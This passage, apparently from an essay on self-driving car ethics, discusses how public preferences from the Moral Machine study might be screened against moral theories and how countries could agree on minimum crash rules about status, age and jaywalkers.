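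The beliefs that citizens share may differ from country to country, so this approach can produce different crash rules. It is less helpful for finding a minimum set of rules for the whole world, because Rawls designed it for liberal democracies.

### Screening public preferences

Savulescu and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, and apply it to the Moral Machine. The procedure adapts a method that Rawls made famous, in which a person compares her judgments about cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, and the moral theories stay fixed because the aim is to find a defensible policy, not to settle which theory is correct.

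The procedure has four main steps:

1. *Screen the data.* Researchers look for answers that depend on wording, question order or mood. They check that the sample represents the population and that people understood the questions and had time to think. Where they can, they also compare what people say with what they do. For example, some studies using virtual reality or real animals found people more willing to sacrifice some to save more than their answers to hypothetical dilemmas suggested.
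2. *Let members of the public deliberate.* Citizens' juries can clarify what people care about and which principles lie behind their preferences.
3. *Compare the preferences with ethical theories.* Policymakers and experts check which theories support each preference. Savulescu and colleagues favour using theories that philosophers take seriously after decades of criticism, with some weight for principles that are popular with the public.
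4. *Choose a policy.* Policymakers reject a preference that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is. A popular preference that fits several theories has a strong claim to shape policy. When the theories are divided, the method has no fixed rule, though policymakers can give more weight to theories that better reflect public opinion.

The resulting policy still has to go through the democratic process. Savulescu and colleagues also want ethicists to audit what the cars do on the road.

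They test the method on three of the nine preferences, using three theories. Utilitarianism favours the outcome with the most well-being. Their simplified version of contractualism favours what you would choose if you didn't know which person in the crash you would be. The Kantian approach treats everyone's dignity as equal and forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others.

| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian approach | Conclusion |
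|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | supports | supports | opposes | should influence policy |
| The young over the old | supports | supports, at least for large gaps | opposes | perhaps, for large gaps |
| Females over males | opposes | opposes | opposes | reject |

On saving the greater number, Savulescu and colleagues add evidence from a study called Intensive Care Lifeboat. Of its 109 participants, 107 chose to save five lives instead of one, and two wanted to toss a coin. If the Kantian approach requires a coin toss, it therefore conflicts sharply with public opinion. Germany's Ethics Commission interpreted equal dignity differently, as a reason not to steer a car into someone who wasn't in danger. That fits the public's weak preference for staying on course, though this preference may only be a bias towards leaving things as they are.

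Participants in the lifeboat study also chose between infants with different life expectancies. They favoured the infant who would live longer if the difference was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss if it was small, such as between 40 and 41 years. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might likewise spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. However, neither infant in the study had lived for long, so the participants' answers don't show how much people think an old person's past should count.

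Savulescu and colleagues also consider disability, which the Moral Machine didn't test. In the lifeboat study, participants prioritized people without a disability over people with one, even when the disability was mild. The researchers don't think this preference is enough to justify a policy, because people may be wrong about how disability affects well-being. Many disabled people report being highly satisfied with their lives.

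Savulescu and colleagues' screening of the Moral Machine data is the least convincing part of their analysis. They conclude that the preferences are genuine and global, partly because the preferences varied little between demographic groups, which also makes the excess of young men among respondents less worrying. But most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat people equally regardless of age when given that option, so the preference for the young hasn't clearly met the method's requirement that results survive irrelevant changes in wording.

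### Three rules under a common minimum

Suppose several countries want a common minimum standard for how self-driving cars act in unavoidable crashes, with each legislature making its own rules within it. The countries consider three rules: spare people of higher status, spare the young, and protect jaywalkers less. Under the standard, people who bear extra risk from a rule must have a good reason to accept it, and cars must still do what they can to avoid hitting them.

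The countries would then consider each rule in turn:

1. *Spare people of higher status.* This rule fails everywhere. A homeless pedestrian has no good reason to accept that an executive's life matters more than hers. A supporter might argue that more people depend on executives, but that would at most justify a rule about dependants, and some homeless people have children while some executives live alone.
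2. *Spare the young.* The countries may disagree about whether this rule meets the first condition. Some might say an 80-year-old can accept it because a child has much more life to lose. Others might say, with the German Ethics Commission, that age should never count. If they put that view into the minimum, the rule falls everywhere. If not, each country can choose between equal treatment and priority for the young when the age gap is large.
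3. *Give less protection to jaywalkers.* A rule that lets cars ignore jaywalkers fails the second condition everywhere. A milder rule could vary by country, since a pedestrian can usually avoid the extra risk by waiting for the green light. That reason doesn't apply where the signals are broken, or to a child who is too young to understand them.

None of the three becomes compulsory everywhere, but every country has to accept the ban on ranking people by status and the duty to try to avoid hitting jaywalkers.

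The countries could set a numerical limit on the jaywalking rule. Suppose they agree that a risk to a jaywalker must count for at least 80% as much as the same risk to someone crossing on green. A car can stay on course, with a 30% chance of killing a jaywalker, or swerve, with a 25% chance of killing a lawful pedestrian. In a country that chose the 80% minimum, the jaywalker's risk would count as 24% and the car would stay on course, while in a country that weighed both people equally it would swerve.

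- In a country that counts both risks equally, the car swerves, because 25 is less than 30.
- In a country that counts the jaywalker's risk at 80%, the car stays on course, because 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is less than 25.

If the jaywalker's chance of dying were 45%, the car would swerve in both countries, since 0.8 × 45 = 36. A country that counted the jaywalker's risk at only half would keep the car on course, because 0.5 × 45 = 22.5, but the minimum forbids that weighting. The 80% figure is arbitrary, and the countries would have to negotiate it.

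Local rules can also conflict, as when a country favours both the young and the lawful, and a boy crosses on red while an adult crosses on green. The country might decide not to count jaywalking against children, because they are worse at judging traffic.

The table shows how the mixed schemes would probably treat the three rules. Most of the entries are inferences from their general principles.

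| | Higher status | The young | Jaywalkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong's limits | forbidden if the case for it rests on falsehoods; otherwise disputed | may vary | may vary |
| Human-rights minimum | forbidden | disputed | a mild rule may vary |
| Public reason | forbidden | allowed only if old people could accept the reasons | allowed only if jaywalkers could accept the reasons |
| Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice | probably forbidden | perhaps allowed for large gaps | the theories may disagree |

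Savulescu and colleagues leave status and jaywalking undecided, but they expect moral theories to disagree about responsibility for risk. A utilitarian would ask what happens if cars protect careless people less, including whether fewer people take risks. A contractualist could also ask what each person deserves.

### Who sets the minimum?

Whoever writes the common minimum has power over every country's local choices. A few countries have produced most of the published guidelines on AI. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 documents, about two-thirds of them from 2017 to 2019. The United States produced 58, the United Kingdom 24 and Germany 20, while Latin America produced seven and Africa one. The true imbalance may be smaller, because the team could only use documents in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish.

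People outside Europe also read European guidelines. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined Chinese academic papers, 110 of which referred to ethical guidelines for AI. More than half of these cited EU documents, and about a quarter cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Chinese scholars therefore know the European rules, but they may not agree with them. Thirty-seven of the papers cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

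Defenders of a common minimum can reply that people may come to support an idea that first reached them through force. Wong told Marshall that the Chinese concept of rights developed while Western powers were imposing their will on China and Chinese officials had to answer them in Western terms. Chinese thinkers later applied the concept to individuals as well as states. But this doesn't justify imposing a minimum in the hope that people will accept it later. It would be fairer to give every country a say in writing it, and to keep it short.

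Having no minimum also leaves some people with power over others, because a minority that loses a local vote would have no common rule to appeal to.

### Agreement on words

Countries can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 groups of principles in the guidelines, including fairness, privacy and transparency. They cite an earlier review of 36 documents, all of which mentioned fairness or non-discrimination. But one document in their own sample linked fairness to AI creating opportunities for everyone, while another defined it as AI not harming people unjustly. Under most documents, developers were accountable for their systems, and under some, so were users and even algorithms.

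The review classed 98% of the documents as guidelines with no legal force, so their writers could leave such differences unresolved, but people writing crash rules couldn't. Two countries might both promise to treat road users fairly, and then one might ignore age while the other spares the young so that more people get a full life. A specific rule, such as the EU's ban on weighing personal characteristics, would reveal more of this disagreement before countries signed, but fewer might then be willing to sign.

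Vague principles can be useful if a court has the power to interpret them. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention driverless cars, but judges could apply its ban on discrimination to a particular crash rule, and their decision would guide other countries. Without a court or something similar, each government can interpret the principle to suit itself.

### Whose theories do the screening?

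A screen can also favour one culture's moral views through its choice of theories. The three theories that Savulescu and colleagues use all come from Western philosophy. Like Kuilman and colleagues' six principles, they leave little room for respect for elders, and all three would probably oppose cars that spared the old. Wong complains that universalists often dismiss other moral traditions without studying them in depth. After studying Confucian ethics, he concluded that its best versions can't be said to be mistaken, and he thinks the same of some Western theories.

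Policymakers could add Confucian ethics to the list, since Savulescu and colleagues say they chose only three theories because they lacked space for more. But if policymakers then simply counted theories, sparing the old would still lose by three to one, and by more if several versions of utilitarianism were listed separately. The method therefore needs a way to decide which theories count as distinct and how much weight each should get.

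Policymakers could instead give more weight to principles that are popular in each country. This would help people who value respect for elders, but it could also help people who look down on the homeless. Because of this danger, Savulescu and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on theories that have survived criticism.

Policymakers could also ask how each side would justify its rule to the people it disadvantages. Supporters of sparing the old might tell a child that she will benefit when she is old, but a child who dies under the rule never will. Supporters of sparing the young can tell an old person that he has already had the years the child would lose. He may answer that his remaining years matter as much to him as the child's do to her, and a country that accepts this answer has a reason to treat young and old equally.
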